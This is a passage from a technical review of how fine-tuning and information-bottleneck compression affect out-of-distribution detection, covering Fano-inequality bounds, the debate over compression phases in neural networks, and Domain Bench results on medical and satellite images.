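For networks that compress only partly, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which links information to the lowest achievable error rate. Let $D$ be the domain of an image, either slide or X-ray, and let $e$ be the error rate of any method that guesses $D$ from the representation. With two possible domains, the inequality becomes

$$H_b(e)\ge H(D)-I(D;Z),\qquad H_b(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e).$$

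In an even mixture of slides and X-rays, $H(D)$ is 1 bit. If the representation carries 0.9 bits about the domain, every detector misclassifies at least 1.3% of images. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%, and with 0.1 bits it is 32%. Detection can therefore become unreliable even when the representation retains some domain information.

The inequality implies that a low error rate proves the representation carries a lot of information about the domain, but a high error rate doesn't prove that it carries little, because the score may not capture that information. Yang and colleagues say in their discussion that their experiments establish lower bounds on the information and do not measure it.

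Their X-ray test shows how loose these bounds can be. The ResNet-50 fine-tuned on colon slides accepted 41.0% of X-rays with one score and 3.3% with another. The threshold also rejects 5% of slides, so the error rates on an even mixture of slides and X-rays are 23% and about 4%. By Fano's inequality, the first error rate implies that the representation carries at least 0.22 bits about whether an image is a slide or an X-ray, and the second implies at least 0.75 bits. Both scores use the same network, so the higher bound applies. The same calculation gives at least 0.83 bits for the frozen DINOv2, which accepted 0.1% of X-rays.

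This test shows that the fine-tuned network kept most of the information needed to separate slides from X-rays, but the worse score did not use it. The X-rays were unusually easy to detect with this network's confidence score, and the gap between the two networks was wider for other outliers.

### Detectors that learn without labels

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, had earlier proved a related result about detectors that learn without class labels. Such a detector trains on a substitute task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Suppose an input has two independent parts, where $x_1$ determines the answer to the substitute task and $x_2$ determines the class. A minimal sufficient representation for the substitute task then carries no information about $x_2$, so it cannot help a detector distinguish familiar classes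 from unfamiliar ones. The proof has the same structure as the one for domain features, with the substitute task in place of the label.

Yang, Yu and Desell prove a lemma showing that, under the same assumptions, choosing the training images by class does not bring back class information. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, selecting images by their value of $x_2$ leaves the distribution of $x_1$ unchanged. The substitute task therefore stays the same, and solving it still does not require the network to learn about the classes.

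To test the prediction, they withheld a quarter of the classes from each of three datasets and used them as in-domain outliers. SimCLR, one of the label-free methods, trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. In the dataset of face photographs, the classes are expressions, but the network can match the copies by recognising the face and ignoring the expression. The table also includes CLIPN, a version of CLIP adapted for outlier detection and used without training on the task.

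| Method, AUROC on withheld classes | Facial expressions | Car models | Dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, MSP | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbour | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbour | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 58.7% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The label-free methods did little better than guessing, except for SimCLR on dishes. The theorem does not cover CLIPN, because captions act as a kind of label. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that the captions in CLIPN's training data often name car models and dishes. A word such as "angry", however, may go with a picture of a fist and no face.

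Strict independence is rare, and SimCLR did reasonably well when the withheld classes came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, where classes differ more visibly. Label-free methods can also perform well on out-of-domain outliers, which usually differ in the features that the substitute task requires. The failure is specific to new classes that resemble the familiar data. Collecting more data in advance cannot eliminate such classes, since a set of disease images assembled today contains no examples of future diseases.

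### A test with two bits

The theorems about domain features and about label-free learning use almost the same mathematics. The label-free theorem applies to features that vary within the training data, such as facial expressions, while the domain-feature theorem applies to features that stay constant, such as whether an image is a slide or an X-ray when every training image is a slide.

Suppose each input consists of two bits. The label bit is a fair coin toss and equals the label, and the extra bit is independent of it. With $\beta=2$, a bit of information about the label lowers the bottleneck loss by twice as much as a bit about the input raises it. The table shows the loss for each choice of what the representation keeps.

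| What the representation keeps | Loss if the extra bit varies in training | Loss if the extra bit is constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Label bit only | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Extra bit only | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Neither bit | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If the extra bit is a fair coin toss in training, keeping it adds 1 to the loss with no benefit, so the best representation drops it. The same applies to the facial expressions, because representing them adds to the loss and doesn't help with the substitute task. This result still has to extend from the familiar expressions to the withheld ones, but a network that doesn't represent the difference between a smile and a frown probably won't represent surprise either.

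Now let the extra bit be 0 for slides and 1 for X-rays. It is always 0 in training, so it has no entropy, and copying it into the representation adds no information about the training inputs. A representation that keeps both bits therefore has the same loss, −1, as one that keeps only the label bit.

If the network kept only the label bit, an X-ray gets exactly the same representation as a slide, and no feature-based score can detect it. If the network kept both bits, the X-ray gets a value that never occurred in training, so detecting it is trivial. Over an even mixture of slides and X-rays, the label-only representation carries 0 bits about the domain and the two-bit representation carries 1 bit, but minimising the loss on slides does not determine which one the network learns.

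The gap does not depend on the choice of $\beta$ or on having only two bits. In the derivation by Tishby and colleagues, the condition for the best encoding of an input $x$ includes the factor $p(x)$, the probability of that input. For an input that never occurs in training, this factor is zero, so the condition holds whatever the network does with that input. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, make the same restriction explicit in their definition of minimality, which requires the relation between representations to hold only with probability one under the input distribution.

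A network can therefore have no information about the domain on the training data and still detect outliers. Even the unchanged DINOv2 has no information about the domain on that data. The proof by Yang and colleagues excludes variables with zero entropy, so strictly speaking it does not cover a domain feature that is constant in training, though it can cover one that varies among slides, such as the shade of the stain. Even then, a network could respond identically to every shade of pink that occurs in slides and still have a unit that responds only to the grey of an X-ray.

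The same example can represent pretraining if both bits vary in the pretraining data and the label specifies both. Keeping both bits gives a loss of 2 − 4 = −2, compared with 1 − 2 = −1 for keeping one, so the pretrained network keeps the extra bit. If fine-tuning uses only inputs whose extra bit is 0, keeping that bit adds nothing to the loss. The bottleneck loss can therefore explain why broad pretraining gives a network domain features, but it does not favor removing the features that are constant in the fine-tuning data.

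### What could remove a constant feature

The theory predicts blindness to outliers only with an additional assumption about how networks treat inputs unlike the training data. Regularisation is one candidate. Suppose a single unit computes $w_1b_1+w_2b_2$, where $b_1$ is the label bit and $b_2$ is the extra bit. If $b_2$ is always 0 in training, changing $w_2$ doesn't affect the network's predictions during training. The gradient of the training loss with respect to $w_2$ is therefore zero, and ordinary gradient descent leaves $w_2$ at its starting value. In a pretrained network, that value may be large enough to make the unit respond strongly to X-rays.

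Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, changes the outcome by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, plain gradient descent would reduce $w_2$ to about 37% of its starting value after 20,000 steps. The weight $w_1$ also shrinks, but the training loss pushes it back up because the unit uses it to predict the label. With enough training, the network stops responding to the extra bit. How quickly this happens depends on the training settings, not on the bottleneck loss.

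A bias towards simple functions could have the same effect, because a function of the label bit alone is simpler than a function of both bits. For a pretrained network, though, the effect depends on what counts as simple. If training favours the smallest change to the existing function, a network that already represents the extra bit will probably keep representing it.

Computing the bottleneck loss over slides and X-rays together would also resolve the ambiguity, because the extra bit would then vary and keeping it would increase the loss. But a classifier trained only on slides does not minimise that combined loss.

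Even for features that do vary in training, the theory must also assume that some part of training other than the usual cross-entropy loss compresses the representation, because that loss has no term that penalises information about the input. In the two-bit example, the loss is equally low whether the representation keeps both bits or only the label bit. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy add that in a network without noise, $I(X;Z)$ often does not depend on the weights, since different inputs produce at least slightly different activations. "Compression" then has to mean something else, such as the activations for inputs of the same class moving close together.

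### When the input determines the label

Most classification datasets give each image exactly one label, so the label is a function of the input. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, showed that the bottleneck loss then has an awkward property. By the data-processing inequality, a representation carries at least as much information about the input as about the label. For any $\beta$ greater than 1, this gives

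$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;Z)-\beta I(Z;Y)\ \ge\ (1-\beta)\,I(Z;Y)\ \ge\ (1-\beta)\,H(Y).$$

A copy of the label reaches this lower limit, because $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Z;Y)$ both equal $H(Y)$. The best representation is therefore the label itself, or a relabelled version of it, for every $\beta$ above 1. When $\beta$ is below 1, the best representation keeps no information about the input. Changing $\beta$ therefore does not adjust the amount of compression gradually, although it was meant to.

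Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. They trained a network with a noisy two-unit bottleneck and an explicit penalty on information about the input, and found only three kinds of solution across all penalty strengths. Without a penalty, the representation carried about 11.5 bits about the image, although a digit's label needs only 3.3. With a moderate penalty, each digit formed one compact cluster and the representation carried little beyond the label. With a strong penalty, all the images collapsed into a single cluster. The collapse occurred at a $\beta$ of about 2.2 instead of the theoretical 1, probably because of practical limits on the optimisation.

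Noisy labels make intermediate solutions possible in principle. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognised that without noise the required information is $H(Y)$, however complicated the rule linking inputs to labels. They made the labels in their experiment slightly random, so that the input gave 0.99 bits of information about a one-bit label. But Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that when the relation is only slightly noisy, the best solutions found by varying $\beta$ still lie close to a copy of the label. A few ambiguous images in a dataset would therefore not move the solutions far from that copy.

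Full compression would therefore remove far more than the domain features. With six equally common tissue types, the representation would carry only 2.6 bits about a training image. If the network compressed other inputs in the same way, each outlier would get exactly the same representation as a familiar tissue type, and a feature-based score could detect neither an X-ray nor an unseen tissue type.

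Fine-tuning helped RoBERTa detect unseen news categories, so the fine-tuned representation must have contained more than the label. To explain such results, compression has to be partial and remove domain features faster than details of the class features. The bottleneck loss doesn't provide this when the label is a function of the input, because its optimum discards both kinds of feature.

Yang and colleagues' remedy also relies on networks falling short of the optimum. It uses the frozen DINOv2 to reject out-of-domain inputs, then the fine-tuned network to detect unseen classes among the remaining inputs. The second step works only if the fine-tuned network keeps more information about the class features than a minimal representation would.

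## Measurements of what trained networks keep and discard

The usual classification loss doesn't reward a network for discarding information, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether real networks compress. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2017, but they have disagreed about the results, and even more about whether their methods measured information at all.

### Two phases in a small network

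Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby worked with networks small enough to examine completely. The inputs were all 4,096 possible strings of 12 bits, each with one of two labels. The hidden layers became successively narrower, and the last had three units. Each hidden unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

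During training, the layers first gained information about both the input and the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a random sample of the data at each step. Once the network fits the data, the average update becomes small compared with its random variation, and the weights start to move mostly at random. They argued that this random movement erases details of the input that aren't needed to predict the labels. They also proposed that this compression is why deep networks generalise, meaning that they do well on new examples. If they were right, any classifier trained for long enough on a narrow task should lose the information it doesn't need, whatever its design.

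### The effect of the activation function

Saxe and colleagues replied in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They first reproduced the two phases using the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a much more common function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With ReLU, the hidden layers had no compression phase, and their information about the input rose throughout training. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and with two other ways of estimating information.

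Saxe and colleagues explained the difference with a model whose single hidden unit multiplies a random input by a weight and applies tanh. While the weight is small, increasing it spreads the activations over more bins, so the measured information rises. When the weight is large, tanh saturates, and almost every activation is close to −1 or 1. At a weight of 100, about 99% of inputs from a standard normal distribution land in the two outermost bins. The bin then gives little more than the input's sign, which is about 1 bit of information.

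ReLU has no upper limit. Half of the inputs still give zero, but the others spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the measured information keeps increasing. Weights usually grow during training, which pushes tanh units into saturation. The compression phase could therefore come from the shape of the activation function rather than from the network learning which details are irrelevant.

Compression did not require random updates either. When Saxe and colleagues computed every update from the whole training set, which removes the randomness, the tanh networks compressed about as much as before and the ReLU networks still did not.

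The link between compression and generalisation also failed to hold. A tanh network trained on only 30% of the inputs compressed strongly but overfitted, doing worse on new examples than on its training data. Some linear networks, whose units apply no activation function, generalised well without compressing, while others with similar information curves overfitted badly.

### Losing irrelevant information while total information rises

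The paper's most important result for outlier detection comes from another experiment with a linear network. Saxe and colleagues gave it 100 inputs, of which 30 were relevant to the answer and 70 were noise. During training, the hidden layer's information about the relevant inputs rose. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell, but its total information about the inputs showed no compression phase.

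A measurement of total information can therefore miss the kind of loss that the theory predicts. Suppose separate groups of units carry the relevant and irrelevant inputs. If the information about relevant inputs rises from 2 to 8 bits while the information about irrelevant ones falls from 5 to 3, the total rises from 7 to 11 bits, even though the network has discarded 2 bits about the irrelevant inputs. In the experiment, the network discarded information about irrelevant inputs while learning the task, without a separate phase afterwards.

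In a linear network, the ordinary training loss is enough to cause this, even without a term that directly penalises information. An irrelevant input that influences the output adds random error to the prediction, so gradient descent reduces its influence.

However, the mechanism works only if the irrelevant input varies. It could make a network discard the shade of stain on tissue slides, but not a feature that is the same in every training image.

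### The dispute over ReLU

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the paper's public review, under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount the exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues responded with the two additional estimators and again found no compression with ReLU. Another group later applied its own estimator to the disputed ReLU case and found both phases.

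Shwartz-Ziv's *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) collects further studies that found compression with ReLU, including some on MNIST. In one of these studies, ordinary cross-entropy training produced no compression phase, but one appeared when the researchers added weight decay. *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) reports that some hidden layers of ReLU networks go through both fitting and compression phases, while others only fit.

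The wider literature is just as divided. Lorenzen and colleagues group 21 studies by result, following an earlier review. Six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the six that found none, a study of infinitely wide networks.

### Why the true value is infinite or constant

Much of the disagreement comes from the quantity being measured, the mutual information between a network's inputs and its activations. A standard network adds no noise, so each input determines its activations exactly. If the inputs are continuous, one can generally recover them from the activations to unlimited precision, so the mutual information is infinite before, during and after training.

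On a finite dataset the value is finite but usually constant, because different inputs almost always produce different activations. For the 4,096 strings, that constant is $\log_2 4096=12$ bits. When Saxe and colleagues repeated the calculation at the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training.

To get a number that changes, researchers group activations into bins or add imaginary noise to them. The network contains neither, so it doesn't determine the right bin width or noise strength. When Saxe and colleagues changed only the bins, the compression vanished in most layers of the same tanh network. They spaced the bin edges evenly along the tanh function's input instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins near output values of −1 and 1.

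Adding noise only for the measurement causes a similar problem. A network that multiplies its input by 10 and then by 1 computes the same function as one that multiplies by 1 and then by 10, so the two generalise identically. But with a standard normal input and noise of variance 1 added to the middle value, that value carries 3.3 bits about the input in the first network and 0.5 bits in the second.

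### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided the arbitrary choice by studying networks whose hidden layers really are noisy. These layers carry a finite amount of information about the input, which can fall during training. They found that it falls when the representations of inputs from the same class move closer together, because the noise then makes them harder to tell apart. They concluded that the earlier experiments with bins had been tracking the same clustering.

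Activations can cluster without losing information about the input. Suppose a unit gives eight training images eight different activations, so it carries 3 bits about which image it received. Training then moves the four images of one class to within 0.01 of −0.9 and the four of the other class to within 0.01 of 0.9. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, each class now fits into one bin, and the measured information is 1 bit. But the eight activations are still different, so the exact information is still 3 bits.

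An outlier with an activation of 0.87 would fall into the same bin as the second class, so the binned representation could not reveal it. A detector that uses the actual activations can detect it, because the outlier is three times as far from the centre of the cluster as any familiar image. The Mahalanobis score would magnify this difference. Measured compression therefore doesn't show that a detector has lost the information it needs. Tighter clusters could make outliers easier to detect, provided the outliers don't move into the clusters too.

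### Adjusting the measurement to the network

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) argued that fixed bins are especially unsuitable for ReLU, because the largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and between stages of training. If the bins cover the largest value ever reached, all the activations of a layer with small values may fall into the lowest bin. They instead chose new bin edges for each layer and epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. With these bins, a layer does not appear to gain information merely because all its activations have grown.

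On the 12-bit task, ReLU networks that differed only in their random starting weights behaved differently. Some compressed first and fitted later, some only fitted, and some did neither. Averaged over 50 networks, these effects mostly cancelled out. Compression did appear on average with several other activation functions that have no upper limit, including Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. Compression therefore does not require saturation, though tanh networks still compressed most. The Transformers in the fine-tuning studies of text generally use GELU, which closely resembles Swish, so the negative results for ReLU may not apply to them.

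Regularisation had a more consistent effect. When Chelombiev and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights and is closely related to weight decay, ReLU networks compressed strongly late in training. Even the smallest penalty had a visible effect. Accuracy on new examples also kept improving, whereas networks trained without the penalty overfitted. Across networks, accuracy correlated with compression in the final layer but not in the hidden layers.

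The effect of weight decay on compression matters for outlier detection because weight decay is also one of the few things that could make a network stop responding to a feature that is constant in training. It might therefore both cause the measured compression and make the network miss outliers. Chelombiev and colleagues tested only its effect on compression, since all their inputs came from the training task.

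Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, replaced estimation with a formula from statistical physics that gives the information in very large layers. The formula requires the weights to remain sufficiently random, so they fixed the directions that each layer's weights respond to and trained only the strength of each response. They found that compression can occur with ReLU, but they found no clear relation between compression and generalisation. They assumed a little noise only for the calculation, since the networks themselves ran without it, so the noise level was somewhat arbitrary.

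### Exact information in low-precision networks

Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values per unit, as in the 8-bit networks that run on some mobile devices. The networks rounded their activations as part of their computation during training, so the researchers could count the states and calculate the information exactly instead of estimating it.

They found compression in the last hidden layer and the output layer with tanh, but only in the output layer with ReLU. Binning alone therefore does not explain the original result or the failure to reproduce it with ReLU. The table compares the main results for hidden layers on the 12-bit task.

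| Method of making the information finite | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Equal bins over the range of activations | Compression | No compression |
| Equal bins over the numbers entering tanh | No compression in most layers | No test |
| Bins adjusted to each layer and epoch | Compression | Varies with the starting weights; strong compression with an L2 penalty |
| Exact calculation in an 8-bit network | Compression in the last hidden layer only | No compression |

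Lorenzen and colleagues also trained ReLU networks on MNIST. When they forced all the information through a layer of two units, small compression phases appeared, but accuracy reached only about 90%. Networks with wider layers exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training. Even at 8-bit precision, almost every digit image had its own pattern of activations.

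In terms of mutual information, an ordinary-sized network may therefore discard almost nothing about its training inputs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its representation approaches a copy of the label. But the information may become much harder for a simple detector to use, for example if it remains only in tiny differences between activations.

### What can be recovered from the layers of larger networks

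Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured usable information instead. They examined nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. A convolutional layer reads its input one small patch at a time. For each layer, they trained a linear decoder on 40,000 patches to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output, then tested it on 8,000 others. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces, so 1 means perfect reconstruction.

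In seven of the nine networks, recoverability among the layers with filters larger than a single pixel fell from about 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. Most of this apparent compression also occurred with random weights. When Spiridonov and colleagues randomized a layer's weights and left its inputs unchanged, recoverability usually changed little. The best predictor of recoverability was the number of directions in which the layer's input varied, relative to the number of output channels, and a layer with too few channels loses information with or without training.

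To isolate the effect of training, they subtracted recoverability with random weights from recoverability with trained weights. They also copied properties of the trained weights into the random weights, one at a time. The table gives some of the results, averaged over each network's layers.

| Network | Trained minus random | Copying the directions of the trained weights | Copying their relative strengths | Copying how often units are active |
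|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.103 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
| VGG16 | −0.029 | +0.029 | −0.025 | −0.068 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.003 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | +0.039 | +0.079 | −0.018 | −0.031 |

In 10 of 13 networks (nine trained on ImageNet and four further versions trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100), the trained weights kept less of the input than random weights did. But in five of the nine ImageNet networks, the average difference was at most 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues consider too small to distinguish from the effect of the decoder. In most networks, the total difference combined opposing effects. The directions of the trained weights preserved more of the input than random directions did, but the weights' uneven strengths and the larger number of inactive units reduced the amount preserved.

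The comparison between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is the closest to a test of what a narrower task does. In the last layer of ResNet-18, recoverability was 0.93 after training on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 0.49 after training on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Random weights in the same layers gave almost the same difference between the two datasets, so the difference came from what entered the layers and doesn't show that the narrower task preserves more. Representations probably vary in fewer directions when a network has only ten classes to separate, which makes them easier to reconstruct. If so, the earlier layers discarded the information, as the bottleneck theory predicts for a narrow task.

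That interpretation goes beyond the measurements, which compare each layer with its own input rather than with the original image. The last layer can therefore have a high value even if earlier layers lost a lot of information. The values are also lower bounds, because more powerful decoders recovered more from the narrow layers.

### Compression in language models

Language models allow a test on a much broader task. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used saved versions of the OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters to track them during pretraining. The input $X$ was the preceding text and the output $Y$ was the text that followed. Because most long passages occur only once, they described each passage by a sequence of one to four tokens.

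Their estimator is a softer kind of binning. It scales every representation to length one, compares it with a set of randomly chosen directions, and divides it among them so that nearer directions receive a larger share. Averaging the shares over many representations gives a probability distribution $\hat z$. The information about the input is the amount by which the entropy falls, on average, when the average covers only representations with the same input label:

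$$I(X;Z)=H(\hat z)-\sum_x p(x)\,H(\hat z\mid X=x).$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token rose first. Information about the current token then fell slowly over most of pretraining, starting around when the prediction loss levelled off. The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The smallest model went through the first phase but compressed little afterwards. The rise and the later fall are the two phases that Tishby's theory predicts, here in networks much larger than those of 2017.

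Conklin and colleagues describe the larger models as close to optimally compressed because their information about the output nearly equals their information about the input. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the limit they compare with is simplified, and the true limit may require a model to keep more about the input. They also suggest that preceding and following text become almost indistinguishable as sources of information in longer sequences. The two quantities would then be nearly equal even in a model that had discarded little. The fall in information about the current token is better evidence of compression, although it may reflect clustering, as with other binned estimates.

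Compression correlated with performance across 47 models. Those with more information about the output for each bit about the input had higher average scores on six benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.52. Information about which of two answers people preferred predicted the scores better, at 0.76. In two model families, later training to follow instructions could increase this preference information while hardly changing the total about the input, so further training evidently does not always make a language model compress its input much more.

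Frozen language models detect texts from other sources well, even if pretraining compresses the input, because features that identify a text's domain help predict the next token. The word "plaintiff", for example, is more likely in a court judgment than in a film review, so a model that distinguishes the two predicts better. Language, topic, style and source all help in the same way. A model pretrained on a broad collection of text can therefore compress its input a great deal and still keep most of these features. Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews no longer rewards the model for keeping them.

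Conklin and colleagues did not measure information about the source of a text, so this account of domain features is still inferred from the training task.

### Discarding without a separate phase

The best-supported claim is that training reduces information about features that vary but do not help with the task. Some networks also have a distinct compression phase, but it depends on the activation function, regularisation, starting weights and model size, so it is not a general law of deep learning.

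The information-bottleneck explanation for missed outliers does not need a late compression phase. When Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on newsgroup posts, most of the decline in detection came in the first epoch, while the classifier was still becoming more accurate. That timing fits the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, which lost irrelevant information as it learned the task. On film reviews, detection kept getting worse for nine epochs after accuracy had levelled off, which looks more like a late compression phase. Both patterns could also have causes other than lost information.

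None of these experiments measures the loss of information that matters for detecting outliers. They measure information only over in-distribution inputs, where a constant domain feature contributes zero bits before and after training. A direct test would mix in-distribution inputs with outliers and measure how much information the representation contains about whether an input is an outlier, before and after fine-tuning. The estimator that Conklin and colleagues used could be used for this test, because it accepts any label attached to a text, including whether the text belongs to the task.

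## Tests on narrow datasets such as medical and satellite images

If a classifier discards whatever its classes have in common, it should lose the most information when the classes have the most in common. Yang and colleagues built the Domain Bench benchmark to test this. Its 11 single-domain datasets cover colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images of land use (EuroSAT), small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion), leaf diseases, butterflies, playing cards, food, waste materials, rocks and yoga poses.

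The researchers withheld a random third of each dataset's classes as in-domain outliers and trained on the rest, repeating this with five different selections. For out-of-domain outliers, they used eight other datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, textures, scenes, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and chest X-rays.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, uses the reversed definition of FPR95. Domain Bench almost certainly uses it too, because the softmax results for five datasets are the same in both papers. If so, frozen DINOv2's 0.1% on chest X-rays means that a threshold catching 95% of the X-rays would also flag 0.1% of the colon images. Lower is better under either definition.

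The table gives average FPR95 over ten datasets. Yang and colleagues left Rock out of the averages as an outlier.

| Network | Score | In-domain outliers | Out-of-domain outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbour | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | MSP | 65.4% | 43.0% |
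| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch with a contrastive objective | Nearest neighbour | 61.5% | 32.9% |

The fairest comparison applies the nearest-neighbour score to DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved FPR95 by 18 points on unseen classes but worsened it by almost 25 points on other kinds of image. RoBERTa's results on text show the same reversal.

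The gap between 0.9% for frozen DINOv2 and 38.9% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with MSP is larger but harder to interpret. The two tests differ in network, pretraining data, score and image size (224 pixels wide for DINOv2, 64 for the ResNet-50). Yang and colleagues did not test a frozen ResNet-50, so their results can't show how much fine-tuning changed its performance.

That fine-tuning was also unusually aggressive, lasting 300 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.1. This rate is a hundred times the one Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika used and well above the 0.03 that harmed detection of synthetic images in Müller and Hein's survey. At 0.1, the network may have kept little of what it learned from ImageNet, whatever the target task.

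Domain Bench also lacks a broad dataset trained with the same settings, so it can't show that narrow tasks do more damage than broad ones.

### Colon tissue, digits and X-rays

The paper's abstract reports an FPR95 of 53% for models trained on medical images when the outliers are MNIST digits. In the detailed results, however, 53.0% is the average over all eight out-of-domain sets for the ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue, with MSP as the score, and the figure for MNIST alone is 38.2%.

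| Outliers for the colon ResNet-50 | MSP | ReAct | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 3.3% | 41.0% | 12.4% | 16.7% |
| Scenes | 36.9% | 52.4% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| MNIST digits | 38.2% | 45.7% | 26.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 62.6% | 11.9% | 8.7% |
| House numbers | 63.5% | 77.2% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 64.2% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 72.4% | 72.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
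| Textures | 96.1% | 74.2% | 17.8% | 13.2% |
| Average of the eight sets | 53.0% | 61.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Unseen tissue types | 59.1% | 39.0% | 40.0% | 40.8% |

Even 38.2% is a poor result for telling a handwritten digit from a tissue slide. The 96.1% on textures is no better than guessing, which fits the theory well. A network that sorts tissue by its texture could easily score a photograph of cloth or bark as highly as a slide. But the distance-based scores found most of these outliers using the same network, so its representation had kept much of the information that distinguishes them from tissue.

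Yang and colleagues included the chest X-rays to control for overlap with DINOv2's pretraining data, which they assume contained neither tissue slides nor X-rays. DINOv2 still separated the two almost perfectly, which suggests that a model doesn't need to have seen similar outliers to detect them. Their assumption is plausible, but they don't report checking the pretraining data for medical images.

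They also use the X-rays to argue that fine-tuned networks fail on nearby domains, citing ReAct's FPR95 of 41.0%. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing the energy score. Without the cap, the energy score's FPR95 was only 3.1%, so the 41.0% mainly reflects the choice of score.

### Where fine-tuning did the most damage

The results for individual datasets don't follow the pattern the theory suggests. The next table gives FPR95 for DINOv2, with the in-domain figure before the out-of-domain one.

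| Training data | Frozen, nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned, nearest neighbour | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 67.4% / 0.0% | 31.2% / 1.6% | 37.6% / 0.3% |
| Fashion | 65.6% / 1.8% | 68.5% / 8.4% | 67.7% / 4.9% |
| EuroSAT | 69.1% / 0.3% | 29.8% / 23.4% | 27.5% / 6.4% |
| Garbage | 87.2% / 0.4% | 79.2% / 45.8% | 75.8% / 27.5% |
| Food | 80.0% / 0.6% | 70.8% / 48.4% | 76.5% / 37.3% |
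| Butterfly | 93.0% / 0.0% | 77.6% / 48.7% | 74.8% / 36.7% |
| Yoga | 83.7% / 1.7% | 79.2% / 51.2% | 76.4% / 49.1% |
| Rock | 91.9% / 6.6% | 90.0% / 72.1% | 90.8% / 62.6% |

On colon tissue, fine-tuning roughly halved the in-domain FPR95 and barely harmed out-of-domain detection. By Fano's inequality, the fine-tuned representation's Mahalanobis FPR95 of 0.3% implies that it carries at least 0.82 bits of information about whether an image is a slide or an outlier. The frozen representation carries at least 0.83 bits. Both bounds are the same under either definition of FPR95. The fine-tuned network therefore kept far more information than the zero bits in the collapse theorem's conclusion.

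The follow-up divides its eight datasets into two groups. In Colon, Tissue, EuroSAT and Fashion, all the images come from one kind of sensor or source. Food, Rock, Yoga and Garbage contain ordinary photographs of a narrow range of subjects. Fine-tuned DINOv2 with the Mahalanobis score was much worse at detecting out-of-domain images when the training images were ordinary photographs, with an average FPR95 of 43.5%, compared with 2.4% for the first group.

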